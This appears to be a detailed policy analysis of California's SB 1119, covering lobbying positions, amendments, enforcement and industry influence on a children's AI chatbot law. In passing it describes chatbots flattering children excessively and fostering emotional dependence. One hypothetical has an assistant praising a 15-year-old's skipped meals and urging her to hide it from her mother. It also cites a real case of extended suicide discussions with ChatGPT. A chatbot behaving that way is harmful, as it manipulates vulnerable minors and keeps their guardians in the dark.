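| AIN | Opposed | Opposed | Opposed | Opposed on the list, "unless amended" in the text |
| CalCPA | Not listed | Opposed | Oppose unless amended | Oppose unless amended |
| Children's Advocacy Institute | Opposed | Opposed | Support if amended | Support if amended |
| Parent Collective | Not listed | Opposed | Support if amended | Support if amended |

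CalChamber's April letter was already marked "oppose unless amended". Its position appears to soften in June in the table because the Senate's lists put all opponents under one heading. The Children's Advocacy Institute (2026) also made its opposition conditional in April. It and Parent Collective, which both thought the bill too weak, were the only opponents that clearly changed sides.

No list of positions from August appears to be public, so it is unclear whether the business groups dropped their opposition after the final amendments. The lists above show no civil liberties organization opposing the bill, even though it restricted what chatbots could write and gave companies a reason to check users' ages.

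### Overlap with SB 243

On January 9, before SB 1119 existed, TechNet (2026) and its allies opposed SB 300, another Padilla bill that would have expanded the 2025 law, SB 243, arguing that nobody had yet enforced or interpreted that law. AIN later made the same argument against SB 1119, telling the Assembly Judiciary Committee that the state would be regulating the same conduct twice before it had any record to learn from.

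CalChamber weakened this argument by writing that SB 243 would take effect only in July 2027. TechNet correctly noted that the law's main duties already applied and that only the annual reports would start then. Legislators would also have learned little from those reports about most of what SB 1119 covers, because the reports deal with suicide protocols and crisis referrals, not flattery, time limits or advertising.

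TechNet's more specific complaint was that companies would have to follow two sets of rules at once. Suppose a 15-year-old whose account is linked to her father's tells a chatbot that she has been hurting herself.

| | SB 243 | SB 1119, June 25 version |
|---|---|---|
| Her statement | Refer her to a crisis line or similar service | Refer her to crisis resources and offer timely support within the service |
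| Her father | No duty to tell him | Alert him within 12 hours if there is a substantial risk of harm, and let her know that such alerts are possible |
| Reminders that the chatbot is AI | At least every three hours, with a suggestion to take a break | "Periodically" during long conversations, in language suited to a child |
| Records | Count the referral in an annual report that doesn't identify her | Delete the conversation within 48 hours unless a parent has agreed to longer storage |

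A company could follow both columns with a single protocol. One referral would satisfy both laws, and the alert to her father would be an extra step. The girl would reach SB 243's three-hour mark only if a parent had loosened SB 1119's default time limits, so the reminder rules conflict less than they appear to. The main difficulty was that "periodically" didn't specify a number, so a company could not be sure how often was enough.

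The example also shows two problems besides overlap. If the girl later came to serious harm, the company might already have deleted the conversation her family needed as evidence. The committee's summary of the June version also lists no exception to the alerts for a child whose parent is causing the distress.

TechNet also pointed out that the two laws defined forbidden sexual content differently. SB 243 uses a federal definition of sexually explicit conduct, while SB 1119 referred to "obscene matter" and sexual abuse material. A cautious company could block everything either law covered, but its lawyers would still have to work out where each one applied.

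The overlap justified tidying up the bill, as staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026) suggested, but not abandoning it.

### Psychological harm and excessive flattery

SB 1119 required companies to assess and reduce the risk of four kinds of harm. CalChamber could accept three of them with clearer wording, because companies already know the law on financial loss, privacy and discrimination. It objected to the fourth, "severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological or emotional harm to a reasonable child".

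In a June letter on the twin bill, AB 2023, CalChamber (2026) argued that a developer would have to predict how an imaginary child would feel about a chatbot's reply, though children under 18 differ enormously in maturity and support at home. It also said the bill did not separate severe harm from the disappointment, embarrassment and loneliness that most children go through. CalChamber wanted legislators to remove this category or add objective criteria and examples.

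California courts have some experience with hypothetical children, because they judge a child accused of negligence by what a reasonably careful child of the same age would have done. But that test concerns behavior, and predicting an emotional injury is harder.

But CalChamber overstated how much depended on the phrase. Families could sue only over "actual harm", and the Assembly Judiciary Committee's staff gave self-harm, a worsened mental health condition and a diagnosable psychological injury as examples. The disputed definition mattered more for risk assessments, alerts to parents and lawsuits by public prosecutors, who did not have to show that anyone had been hurt.

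Adding examples like the staff's to the bill would have been a sensible compromise, but removing psychological harm from it altogether would have recreated the gap critics found in the ballot initiative.

The opponents had a better case on sycophancy. The June version of the bill required companies to take measures to prevent excessively sycophantic replies. It defined a reply as sycophantic if it validated a user's preferences or desires and its main purpose or effect was to increase engagement. The reply was excessively sycophantic if it was also likely to substantially impair the user's "autonomy, decisionmaking, or choice".

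A 14-year-old might tell a chatbot that she wants to quit the school band, and the chatbot might tell her to trust her instincts. The reply validates what she wants, and she may well keep chatting. It is hard to say whether the reply impairs her choice or supports it, and a company would have to make that judgment automatically across millions of conversations.

Committee staff replied that the wording came from California's existing privacy law, which uses it to define "dark patterns". But that definition is about user interfaces, such as a website that hides the button for canceling a subscription, and it leaves further detail to regulations. Applying it to the content of a conversation was new, and staff suggested that Padilla clarify the definition.

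CalChamber also complained that "sycophantic" was pejorative and proposed "preference-driven engagement" instead, which would have made the rule no easier to follow. Its suggestion to prohibit specific conduct was more useful.

Even the specific prohibitions could be unclear. The bill required companies to stop chatbots from trying to "diagnose or treat" children or discouraging them from taking breaks. CalChamber asked whether a school chatbot could still suggest journaling or exercise to a stressed student, or write "I'm here if you want to keep talking". A reasonable prosecutor would be unlikely to sue over either reply. But the same offer to keep talking could be kind to a student worried about an exam and harmful to a child who needs urgent help, so a rule about wording alone can't separate the two cases.

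### The cost of audits and risk assessments

The bill required annual risk assessments and annual outside audits, and committee summaries mention no exemption for small companies. AIN argued that this would burden startups most because qualified AI auditors are scarce and expensive. "A large platform can buy its way into that market," it wrote, while most startups could not get access at all.

AIN and CalChamber cited the Digital Services Act, a European Union law on online platforms. CalChamber wrote that companies had spent millions of dollars on outside fees and that each audit began as soon as the last one ended. CalChamber's account is weak evidence about a startup's costs, since the European audits apply only to the very largest platforms and search engines. CalChamber did not estimate in its letters what a small chatbot company would pay. Still, an annual audit has some minimum cost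 whatever the company's size, and the bill held a five-person startup to the same requirements as Google.

CalChamber also doubted that audits would work. An auditor can check whether a company sends an alert within 12 hours, but certifying that a chatbot does not impair children's autonomy is much harder. Researchers still disagree about how technology affects children. CalChamber proposed requiring audits only where there was credible evidence of significant risk or repeated violations, and offering incentives for voluntary audits. That would have been cheaper, but regulators would often have had to wait for signs of trouble. Supporters wanted outside checks partly because they did not trust companies to find and report their own problems.

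CalChamber's sharpest criticism concerned confidentiality. The Attorney General could share audit information with "qualified researchers", and applicants had to meet only one of three criteria to qualify. Promising to follow ethical standards and being able to protect data would apparently have been enough. Legislators had just stopped advocacy groups from receiving audit reports, but the same groups could have applied again as researchers. The definition was much too loose, although the Attorney General's power to set confidentiality terms reduced the risk.

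CalCPA, by contrast, did not object to audits. It argued that accountants were already qualified to check AI systems under their own professional rules, so they should not also have to follow the Attorney General's audit regulations. It wanted other auditors to meet similar standards of independence and competence. CalCPA's members stood to gain work from this arrangement, though the standards were reasonable.

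On risk assessments, CalChamber was right about one detail. Companies had to consider data from actual use, which a company assessing a chatbot before its release doesn't have. Its broader claims were weaker:

- It wrote that companies would have to eliminate every conceivable risk. The bill told them to "reasonably mitigate" risks, and counted only reasonably foreseeable ones.
- It feared that a court would use hindsight to decide what a company should have foreseen. That can happen under any negligence rule, but CalChamber's proposed fix, to judge companies by the information they had at the time, was fair.
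- It warned that companies would have to publish their detailed safety assessments. According to the committee summaries, they had to document the assessments but publish only a child safety policy describing their protective measures.

### Time limits and the 17-year-old

TechNet's best example was a 17-year-old who uses a general assistant for schoolwork. The time limits, the block on memory and the 48-hour deletion would apply to this student as they would to a young child, unless a parent changed the settings. The assistant also could not send notifications between midnight and 6 a.m., or between 8 a.m. and 3 p.m. on school days.

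A student working on a long history paper could therefore run out of time halfway through. The student would then have to explain the project again the next day and would lose the early notes by the end of the week, without being any safer.

TechNet argued that such fixed rules defeated the purpose of the risk assessments, which were supposed to match each product's protections to its dangers. Supporters could answer that these were only default settings, which a parent could change. The Senate Judiciary Committee (2026) described the limits on notifications as minimal. The Los Angeles school district specifically praised the time limits in its letter on AB 2023, which the committee quoted.

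That answer works for a 10-year-old with an attentive parent. It is less convincing for a student about to turn 18, or one whose parents never open the settings. The bill could have treated older and younger children differently, because the age signal it relied on already sorts them into three groups: under 13, 13 to 15, and 16 to 17. A limit that varied by age group, or one that exempted schoolwork, would have met much of TechNet's objection. The schoolwork exemption would have been harder to enforce, since a conversation can start with chemistry and move to subjects unrelated to school, as Adam Raine's use of ChatGPT did.

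### Lawsuits and children's data

TechNet counted three ways to sue a company over a single conversation. An injured person could sue under SB 243, a child or parent could sue under SB 1119, and a public prosecutor could seek penalties under SB 1119. The bill had no provision for combining these cases or reducing one award to account for another.

TechNet had reason to expect some duplicate lawsuits under SB 243 and SB 1119, but less reason to expect duplicate compensation. Overlapping claims are common in American law, and courts generally don't let a person collect twice for the same loss. The two rights to sue also suited different cases. SB 243 guarantees at least $1,000 per violation to someone who can show an injury, which helps when the loss is hard to measure. SB 1119 offered punitive damages, which suited the most serious cases.

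CalChamber raised a stronger objection about prosecutors, who could seek punitive damages on top of civil penalties even if no child had been harmed. Each missed reminder that the chatbot was AI also counted as a separate violation, and the bill did not say how often reminders were due. A company that negligently missed ten reminders to one child could face a penalty of up to $50,000. A court could impose far less, but a small company deciding whether to serve children would have to consider the worst case.

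CalChamber also found what looks like a clear drafting error. The bill barred operators from using a child's personal information for any purpose it did not expressly authorize, but CalChamber could not find any purpose that it did authorize. The rule was not limited to information from chatbots, and it applied to public bodies. Read literally, it would have barred a school district that offered its students a companion chatbot from using their home addresses to mail report cards. Courts would probably reject that reading, but the bill should not have relied on them to correct its wording.

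### Is a chatbot's output protected speech?

The First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict speech, and SB 1119 listed things that companies had to keep chatbots from writing to children. AIN raised this problem more directly than any other opponent, arguing that the ban on excessive sycophancy was so vague that it could lead to censorship, since a company unsure what counted as sycophancy might block harmless replies too. CalChamber didn't mention the First Amendment in its letters.

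The Assembly privacy committee's staff began with *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case. Texas and Florida had passed laws to stop social media companies from removing or hiding certain posts. NetChoice, a technology trade association, challenged the laws with CCIA, which later opposed SB 1119. The Court sent the cases back to lower courts for more analysis, but Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion generally treated a platform's choices about which posts to show as protected speech, even when an algorithm carries them out.

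That seems to help chatbot companies, but staff relied instead on Justice Barrett's separate opinion. Under her reasoning, the First Amendment protects the result when an algorithm applies people's decisions about what to express. If a company lets a large language model make those decisions, it is less clear that any person made an expressive choice. Staff extended this reasoning to chatbots. Programmers write the rules of a traditional program, but a language model infers its own patterns from huge amounts of text, and its developers often can't predict what it will write.

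Several law professors take a similar view. Cass Sunstein of Harvard compared AI to a toaster, which has no right to free speech, but he also warned that restricting AI's speech could violate people's rights. Barrett's opinion is not binding, either, and it concerned systems that sort posts written by people. A chatbot writes new text, so neither her reasoning nor Kagan's settles the question.

Staff's other main support was the May 2025 Florida ruling against Character.AI's free speech defense in the Sewell Setzer case. The ruling came early in the case and let the family's product liability claims go ahead. The parties then settled, so no appeals court reviewed it, and other judges would not have to follow it.

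Staff concluded that California could restrict chatbots' output unless an authoritative ruling said otherwise. They quoted Sunstein: "If AI is operating on its own, it can be stopped". This argument depends largely on whether chatbots do operate on their own. Companies train them, give them instructions and adjust their tone. The Raines' lawsuit relies heavily on OpenAI's written rules for how ChatGPT should discuss suicide, and those rules are human choices about what to say. This put supporters of SB 1119 in a slightly awkward position, because they stressed how deliberately companies design chatbots in order to hold them responsible, while staff answered the free speech objection by stressing how little control people have over each reply. Both points can be true, because a company can design a product carelessly without using it to express an opinion. But the staff's argument weakens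 as companies learn to control their models more precisely.

Staff acknowledged that children have a right to information, but doubted that courts would extend it to text from a chatbot designed to keep them engaged. This understates how much children use chatbots to find information. A 16-year-old who asks about a war or the symptoms of depression wants information, even if the company also wants the conversation to continue. The bill did not prohibit such answers, but a cautious company might give fewer of them.

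### Checking everyone's age

To treat children differently, a company has to check which users are children, which means checking adults too. Privacy advocates often object to age checks because companies may collect identity documents or face scans, and because people may hesitate to ask sensitive questions if they can't stay anonymous. But none of the listed opponents appears to have pressed these objections. CalChamber welcomed the bill's approach to age because it spared companies from building their own age-check systems.

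That approach relied on the age signal from AB 1043, which depends on a parent entering the child's age when setting up a phone or computer. The signal reveals much less about a user than a passport or face scan, but it is easier to get wrong, since it may identify a child using a parent's laptop as an adult. AB 1043 did not cover websites, although another bill by Wicks, AB 1856, proposed adding them.

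The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff stressed that companies would not have to guess users' ages, since they could instead give every user the protections meant for children. But as drafted, this option was hardly usable for a general assistant. The protections included time limits that only a parent could change, so an adult would have been cut off after two hours with nobody able to lift the limit. Most companies with many adult users would have had little choice but to check ages.

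The legal risk is also uncertain. The Assembly Judiciary Committee's staff listed compulsory age estimation among the requirements that courts had blocked in the Age-Appropriate Design Code. SB 1119 has a better chance in court because a signal set by a parent is less intrusive than a company's estimate based on a user's behavior, but the staff did not discuss whether that difference would be enough.

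## What changed in the final text, and what part did AI companies play?

The Assembly amended SB 1119 twice in August 2026. The August 17 amendments made the bill much tougher on companies, but the August 28 amendments removed most of the new burdens and several older ones. The law is therefore weaker than the June 25 version on audits, alerts to parents and lawsuits by families, though it restricts more of what a chatbot may say to a child.

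AI companies took part in the negotiations, and OpenAI endorsed the outcome. Several changes match what companies or their trade associations had asked for, but no public document shows which company obtained which change.

### The June version and the law compared

Summaries of SB 1119 often mix up its versions. GovBuddy's summary describes yearly risk assessments and an annual public report by the Attorney General, but the enacted text on the same page contains neither. The Assembly's analysis of the final bill, in the CalMatters database, reproduces a TechNet letter about a 24-hour limit for alerting parents, even though the Senate had changed that limit in April. The table compares the two texts directly.

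| | June 25 version | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Determining age | Use the age signal, or protect every user as a child | Same choice, with a second method if the signal doesn't settle the user's age |
| Risk assessments | Every year | Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot |
| Risks to reduce | Any reasonably foreseeable risk to children | Risks that the company's assessment identified |
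| Alerts to a linked parent | Within 12 hours, for a substantial risk of any covered harm | As soon as practicable, for an imminent threat of suicide or self-harm; a crisis-line connection can replace the alert |
| Default time limits | One hour per conversation, two hours a day | One hour per continuous session, two hours a day |
| Default notifications | None overnight or during school hours | None at all |
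| Default memory | Conversations deleted within 48 hours | No memory across conversations, with looser rules at ages 16 and 17 |
| Prohibited outputs | Measures that prevent 10 kinds of behavior | Reasonable measures to prevent 14 kinds |
| Advertising | No product advertising in chats | Labeled advertising, with limits on the data behind it |
| Children's data | No sale, sharing or use that the bill did not expressly authorize | No sale of data gathered through the chatbot; other uses only for the service, safety or legal reasons |
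| Audits | Every year, for all operators, once the Attorney General had written rules | First by January 1, 2029, then every two years; smaller companies exempt until 2032 |
| Civil penalties | Up to $5,000 per child for a negligent violation or $15,000 if intentional, plus punitive damages | Same maximums, no punitive damages |
| Lawsuits by families | Actual harm from any violation; punitive damages available | Actual harm from certain violations, with minimums for financial and emotional harm; no mention of punitive damages |
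| Main starting date | July 1, 2027 | July 1, 2027; age determination from January 1 |

The second method of determining age matters mostly for websites. A chatbot app can request the age signal from the phone, but a chatbot in a web browser may not receive one. Without a signal, the company must meet the standard in a 2024 California law on social media, which requires it to have reasonably determined that a user is not a minor. Eichen and Leong explain that the Attorney General's proposed regulations under that law would accept facial age estimation or government identification, but not the user's own word. This change went against the business groups, as CalChamber had welcomed the June version because it spared companies from building their own age checks.

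The other option, protecting every user as a child, became more practical. In the June version, only a parent could lift the two-hour limit, so adult users couldn't remove it. Under the law, the company can lift the limit once it actually knows that the user is an adult. That requires some evidence of age, so this option mainly helps with adults who don't mind the limits.

The final text made risk assessments less frequent and changed what they must include. The June version required companies to consider data from actual use and differences between age groups. The law instead requires a summary of the company's evaluations, a description of its methods, and an explanation if it relied only on public benchmarks (standard tests that anyone can use). CalChamber had correctly pointed out that a company has no data from actual use before it releases a chatbot. But legislators could have kept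 the requirement to consider such data for chatbots already on the market. Dropping it entirely removed a protection against chatbots that behave better in tests than with real children, a problem that had worried the Children's Advocacy Institute.

### What the August 17 amendments tried

The August 17 version required every operator to ensure that its chatbot "does not pose an unreasonable risk of a covered harm to a minor". Lawyers call this kind of obligation a duty of care. If a company breached this duty, a family could have sued without identifying a more specific rule the company had broken, and could have asked for punitive damages.

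The same version would have required companies to:

- keep every conversation with a child for as long as the chatbot was in use, plus 10 years
- notify a parent if possible, and report to local authorities and the Attorney General, within 12 hours of learning that a child user had died or seriously self-harmed
- publish their audit reports, removing only personal information and trade secrets
- stop chatbots, by default, from processing any personal information about a child unless safety strictly required it

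Companies could hardly have followed the last rule, since children's own messages are full of personal information. In June, the bill would have required companies to delete children's conversations after two days, but by mid-August it would have required them to store those conversations for more than a decade. A huge archive of children's private thoughts would itself have been dangerous.

On August 28, legislators removed the duty of care and replaced or dropped the four requirements above. Companies now have to keep only conversations that indicate serious self-harm or a risk of it, and must keep them for at least three years. This requirement begins when the company has alerted a parent or knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations.

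Losing the duty of care mattered more to families. Companies must instead reasonably reduce only the risks identified in their own assessments. The bill had contained this limit until the Senate removed it in April. Now that it is back, a company that overlooks a danger may have no duty to reduce it, although a prosecutor could still argue that the company failed to do the "comprehensive" assessment the law requires.

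### When a company must alert a parent

The disagreement over 12 or 24 hours comes from comparing different versions. The enacted law contains neither number.

| Version | Deadline | What triggers the alert |
|---|---|---|
| March 25 | 24 hours | Substantial risk of any covered harm |
| April 28 and June 25 | 12 hours | Substantial risk of any covered harm |
| August 17 | 12 hours | Conversations about suicide or self-harm that the company knows or should know about |
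| August 28 and enacted | As soon as practicable | A credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm |

Covered harms include financial loss, invasions of privacy and discrimination, so the June version could have required an urgent alert about a child who was spending too much money. The August 17 trigger was still too broad, because a student's request for help with an essay on *Romeo and Juliet* would have counted as a conversation related to suicide. The final wording avoids such false alarms, but it lets a company wait until the danger is imminent. Adam Raine discussed suicide with ChatGPT for months, and it is hard to say when this standard would have required a company to act.

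The law also makes alerting the parent optional. When a company determines that there is an imminent threat, it must do "at least one" of two things: notify the linked parent, or give the child a direct connection to the 988 national crisis line or an equivalent. Choosing the crisis line may reduce the company's other duties, because alerting a parent triggers the duty to keep the conversations, and connecting the child to 988 apparently does not.

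In one clear improvement over the June version, a company no longer has to alert a parent if doing so would risk serious harm to the child, as it might if the parent were violent.

### Romance, flattery and emotional dependence

Five items on the law's list of prohibited behavior have no direct counterpart in the June version or replace something vaguer. Companies must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from:

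- expressing or simulating romantic interest in a child
- claiming to understand the child because of a special relationship
- encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support
- using praise or flattery that is excessive for the context
- encouraging the child to get around parental controls or hide how much they use it

These items only loosely resemble AB 1064, the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025. AB 1064 covered sexual interactions and excessive sycophancy, but its six categories did not separately mention romance or claims of special understanding. The new items are closer to what New York legislators had passed, which built on AB 1064, and to what Assembly staff had recommended in July.

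The rule on flattery is easier to apply than the June definition of sycophancy, which depended on whether a reply impaired the user's "autonomy, decisionmaking, or choice". In the case of the 14-year-old who wants to quit the school band, a company now has to decide whether the praise is out of proportion, which a tester can judge by reading the conversation. Under the June definition, it would have had to decide whether "trust your instincts" impaired her choice.

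The August 17 version also listed "expressing an emotional attachment to the child". Legislators deleted this on August 28 but added "capable of emotion" to the things a chatbot may not claim to be. A chatbot that writes "I'll miss you" expresses attachment and arguably claims an emotion, so the deletion may have changed little.

A small wording change at the start of the list could matter more in court. The June version required "measures that prevent" the behavior, so a family could have argued that a single forbidden reply proved the measures had failed. The law requires "reasonable measures to prevent" it, so a company with good safeguards can defend itself even after its chatbot gives a forbidden reply. This standard suits a technology whose makers can't rule out bad replies, but it gives families more to prove.

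### Memory, advertising and audits

By default, a chatbot may not use a child's earlier conversations in new ones. But the law's definition of memory excludes information needed to keep the child safe, identify the user or apply the user's preferences, including educational settings. A chatbot could therefore remember, without a parent's permission, that a student wants explanations in Spanish.

The rules are looser for 16- and 17-year-olds, who can return to an old conversation as long as the company doesn't use it to build a lasting profile of them. The law also bars a company from turning memory on by default for these users "unless" it has effective safeguards, such as controls that keep the chatbot from bringing up risky topics again. This implies that a company with such safeguards can turn memory on without asking a parent. That seems to conflict with the general rule that only a parent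 can change the setting, and a court or the Legislature may have to clarify the law.

An older student working on a history paper can therefore continue the next day without explaining the project again, which addresses part of TechNet's complaint about the 17-year-old who uses an assistant for schoolwork. The student can still run out of time after an hour, because the time limits barely changed.

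According to a Senate analysis in the CalMatters database, the amendments "refine and loosen" the advertising restrictions. The law allows labeled advertisements based on a child's age, approximate location, device and interest in products during the current session. If a 13-year-old asks which running shoes to buy, the company may show her a shoe advertisement, but it may not use what she has confided about her weight to sell her a diet plan, or choose advertisements based on her activity on other companies' services.

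The rule on personal data now covers only information gathered through the chatbot, which fixes the drafting error CalChamber had found. The law does not mention training AI models on children's conversations, a practice several supporters wanted to ban. Training is not on the list of permitted uses, but a company might argue that it is necessary to "maintain" the service.

The audit requirement changed more than any other. Until 2032, companies with less than $500 million in revenue the previous year do not need an audit. The largest AI companies earn far more than that, but many dedicated companion apps probably don't. Two of the three teenagers' deaths that legislators heard most about involved Character.AI, a dedicated companion service, so some of the products that worried them most could go unaudited until then. The exemption also addresses the American Innovators Network's complaint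 that audits would hurt startups.

The Attorney General will normally receive only a summary of each audit and must have a specific reason to ask for the full report. The public will get a shorter summary on the company's website. Under the June version of the bill, the Attorney General would have received every report in full and published an overview of the industry. The law contains two versions of the audit section, which differ mainly in whether SB 1119 sets its own rules for auditors' independence and competence. Which version applies depends on AB 1405, a separate bill on AI auditors.

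### What a family could claim in June and can claim now

Suppose a 15-year-old, whose account is linked to her mother's, tells a general-purpose assistant that she is skipping meals. Over several weeks it praises her discipline, tells her it understands her better than her family does, and advises her not to worry her mother. She is hospitalized with an eating disorder, and her mother discovers the conversations.

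Under the June version, the mother could have sued over any violation that caused actual harm. She could have argued that the company should have alerted her within 12 hours because the conversations showed a substantial risk of physical harm. She could also have cited the chatbot's encouragement of disordered eating, its advice to keep quiet, and any failure to assess these dangers. If she had won, the court could have awarded punitive damages as well as compensation for her daughter's injuries.

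The missed alert would probably not help her, because the law requires action only for suicide and self-harm, and it lists disordered eating separately from self-harm. She also can't sue over a poor risk assessment, a missing audit or a failure to determine her daughter's age, because only public prosecutors can enforce those duties. Families can sue over five things: the crisis protocol, usage reminders and similar safeguards, default settings, notices that the chatbot is AI, and the list of prohibited behavior.

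That list gives her the best claim, and it improves on the June version's in one respect, by specifically covering the praise and the claim of special understanding. But she would have to show that the company's safeguards were unreasonable, and the company could respond with test results showing that its chatbot usually refused to encourage dieting. If she won, her daughter could recover for the physical injury without meeting a minimum. A claim for emotional harm would require "serious emotional distress", which California courts generally take to mean distress that an ordinary person could not cope with.

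Under the final law, families can sue over a financial loss only if it is more than $1,000 per child. If a chatbot persuaded a boy to spend $800 on virtual gifts to keep their relationship alive, his parents could have sued for the money under the June version, but not under the final one.

Families can still sue under other laws. The mother could bring a negligence or product liability claim like the Raines', and might win punitive damages. The new right to sue doesn't help the Raines, since Adam died before the law existed.

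Prosecutors lost some power too. The June version counted every forbidden reply, and every failure to meet another requirement, as a separate violation. Forty negligent replies to one child could have cost a company up to $200,000. The law keeps the maximum penalties but drops the counting rule, so the company could argue that the forty replies were one violation with a maximum penalty of $5,000, and courts will have to decide. Local prosecutors can no longer ask a court to order a company to change its product, although the Attorney General and families who sue still can.

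### A gap in early 2027

Legislators removed the overlap with SB 243 by deleting that law's rules for known minors, which required a notice that the chatbot is AI, a break reminder every three hours, and measures against sexually explicit images and suggestions.

The deletion has no delayed starting date, so it takes effect with the rest of the law on January 1, 2027. The replacement rules don't start until July 1, so California will apparently have neither set of protections for six months. During that time, operators will still need a suicide protocol and must tell users who could mistake the chatbot for a human that it isn't one. Companies are unlikely to switch off their existing safeguards, but a parent whose child received sexual images in March 2027 could not rely on either rule. Legislators probably didn't intend this gap, since they could have given both changes the same date.

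The replacement rule may also be narrower for sexual images, because SB 1119's category of "obscene matter" leaves out some explicit ones. But the rule also covers written sexual role-play.

### Who took part in the negotiations

OpenAI acknowledges that it took part. Its vice president of global policy, Ann O'Leary, worked with the bill's three authors, according to Forlini. The company described its role as teaching policymakers how the latest models work. It argued that ChatGPT differs from social media because it has no endless feed, and that most teenagers use it for particular projects.

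OpenAI (2026) made a similar argument in its August 28 letter to Newsom, writing that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT turn to it for learning, information, skills or productivity in a given week. That figure would have included Adam Raine, and it doesn't show how many of these teenagers also confide in ChatGPT, as he did.

Other parts of the story rely on unnamed sources. One told Forlini that there had been "moments of intense negotiation" but could not disclose which points caused them. OpenAI's spokesperson said that Google, Meta, Amazon and Anthropic were "equally involved" and that each company had its own arguments. Their involvement is plausible, given what the law requires of them, but OpenAI also had a reason to share responsibility for the compromises. The CalMatters database lists no position for any of the four. It doesn't list one for OpenAI either, probably because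 OpenAI addressed its letter to the governor.

It is also unclear whether the trade associations still opposed the bill at the end. A Senate analysis dated August 31, after OpenAI had endorsed the bill, lists CalChamber, CCIA, TechNet and the American Innovators Network as opponents. But the list also includes Parent Collective, which had offered in June to support an amended bill, so staff may have carried over old positions. The Assembly's analysis of the same text notes that TechNet's letter concerned an earlier version.

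Sam Altman's role is the least clear. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom* relays a Politico report that he tried to speak with the governor in the week of the final amendments to influence the bill. OpenAI would not discuss this on the record. A person familiar with the matter denied that the two men spoke directly that week, which does not rule out that Altman tried to reach Newsom or that their staff talked.

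Approaching Newsom would have made sense because, although he could not amend the bill, the lawmakers behind it needed his signature and had already seen him veto AB 1064. August 28 was also the last practical day to change the wording, because of the 72-hour rule. Gizmodo reported that it was unclear whether Altman had influenced any of that day's changes. On Monday, August 31, shortly before the bill passed, OpenAI published a statement urging Newsom to sign it. The Assembly's final record shows a vote of 69 to 4, with five more votes than the first count.

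### Did Anthropic obtain an exemption?

Forlini reports that Anthropic negotiated its way out of following the bill because the company doesn't allow users under 18. The law does contain a clause that would help Anthropic. Legislators added it on August 28, and it limits most of the law to operators that allow children to use their chatbots.

But the clause names no company, and it exempts adults-only companies from most of the law rather than all of it. They must still determine their users' ages, publish how they do so, and answer to public prosecutors if they fail. An age limit in the terms of service would probably not be enough, because the Attorney General's proposed regulations expressly reject that approach, according to Eichen and Leong. SB 243's suicide protocol also still applies to adults-only companies.

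The exemption is still valuable because the final clause frees adults-only companies from risk assessments, audits and the general duty of care. The August 17 version of the bill had already given them a shorter list of duties, but it included those three. Any company that keeps children out, including Character.AI, can use the exemption if its age checks are good enough.

It also creates a difficulty for families, who can sue under Adam's Law only over duties that apply to companies that permit children. If a 16-year-old gets past an adults-only service's age check and comes to harm, the family might have no claim under this law. A court would have to decide whether a company with weak age checks in effect permits children.

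No public letter or draft shows that Anthropic wrote the clause or was the first to ask for it. Opponents of the twin bill, AB 2023, had already complained in June that its definition of an operator could cover a company serving only adults, so legislators had good reason to fix that whether or not Anthropic pressed them.

### Can anyone trace a change to a company?

In April, committee staff wrote that particular amendments responded to the industry coalition's letter. No comparable record is public for August, so the best available test of the industry's influence is to compare the final changes with earlier public requests.

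| August change | Who had raised the issue |
|---|---|
| Deletion of SB 243's overlapping rules | TechNet; Assembly privacy committee staff |
| No punitive damages under the law itself | TechNet and CalChamber |
| Later and less frequent audits, with an exemption for smaller companies | American Innovators Network; CalChamber; Oakland Privacy, on frequency |
| No access to audit data for "qualified researchers" | CalChamber |
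| Few duties for adults-only companies | Business groups; Anthropic, according to Forlini |
| Looser memory rules at 16 and 17 | TechNet, on the 48-hour deletion; OpenAI, on memory |

Only the last two rows involve individual companies, and the evidence about memory is stronger because OpenAI put its argument in writing. In its August 28 letter, OpenAI called memory "integral" to a safe experience for teenagers because it helps ChatGPT detect worrying patterns and apply safeguards consistently. It also praised policymakers for trying to preserve "responsible uses of memory". Legislators added the looser rules that same day, so OpenAI evidently knew what was in the text or was about to be added.

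Even this doesn't prove that OpenAI caused the change. Its argument was good, but anyone could have made it, since a chatbot that forgets every conversation can't notice a child getting worse over several weeks. OpenAI also got less than it seems to have wanted, because it defended memory for ages 13 through 17 and the looser rules begin at 16.

There is no specific claim about Google, Meta or Amazon to test. Companies that sell advertising benefit from the looser advertising rules, but that is weak evidence that they caused the change.

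The companies did not get everything they wanted. The time limits survived TechNet's objections, and the ban on notifications by default became stricter. Families kept a right to sue, which OpenAI and Common Sense Media had left out of their ballot initiative. The industry as a whole probably influenced the August 28 text considerably, especially on enforcement, while the authors kept the bill's main protections.

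### OpenAI's support and its record in 2025

In 2025, OpenAI argued that state AI laws would cause confusion and burden companies. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, wrote in a post that a proposed federal moratorium on such laws showed how seriously Congress was taking the issue, and that "We support the goal of a strong, national approach." Forlini thinks the post strongly suggests that OpenAI favored the moratorium, though Lehane doesn't endorse it in the quoted words. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally gave tens of millions of dollars to Leading the Future, a political group that opposed state AI laws. OpenAI's lobbyists also worked against AB 1064.

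A year later, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI was "happy to support" SB 1119 and believed it would set the standard for young people's safety. In its letter to Newsom, OpenAI presented its support as a continuation of earlier work, citing its products, policy principles and the ballot initiative. It did not mention its previous opposition to state laws.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI objected to state laws mainly because companies would have to follow many different ones. If other states copy California's law, companies get something close to a national rule without waiting for Congress. That would explain why OpenAI talks about setting a standard, and it would give the company a strong interest in what the first law contains.

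Critics had described that interest more harshly during the dispute over the ballot initiative, accusing OpenAI of trying to write its own rules. Padilla, who had condemned the company's first proposal, later negotiated with OpenAI himself. The public process partly addressed the critics' objection, because committees examined the bill and other groups could seek changes. It did less to address concerns about the final amendments, which were negotiated mostly in private.

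The bill also required OpenAI to change less than many competitors. On August 18, the day after the toughest version appeared, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, which it says automatically covers users it identifies as 13 to 17. Its rules for these users already prohibited romantic engagement, encouragement of emotional dependence, and claims to be human or sentient. Several of the law's prohibitions therefore repeat promises OpenAI had already made, though prosecutors and families can now hold the company to them.

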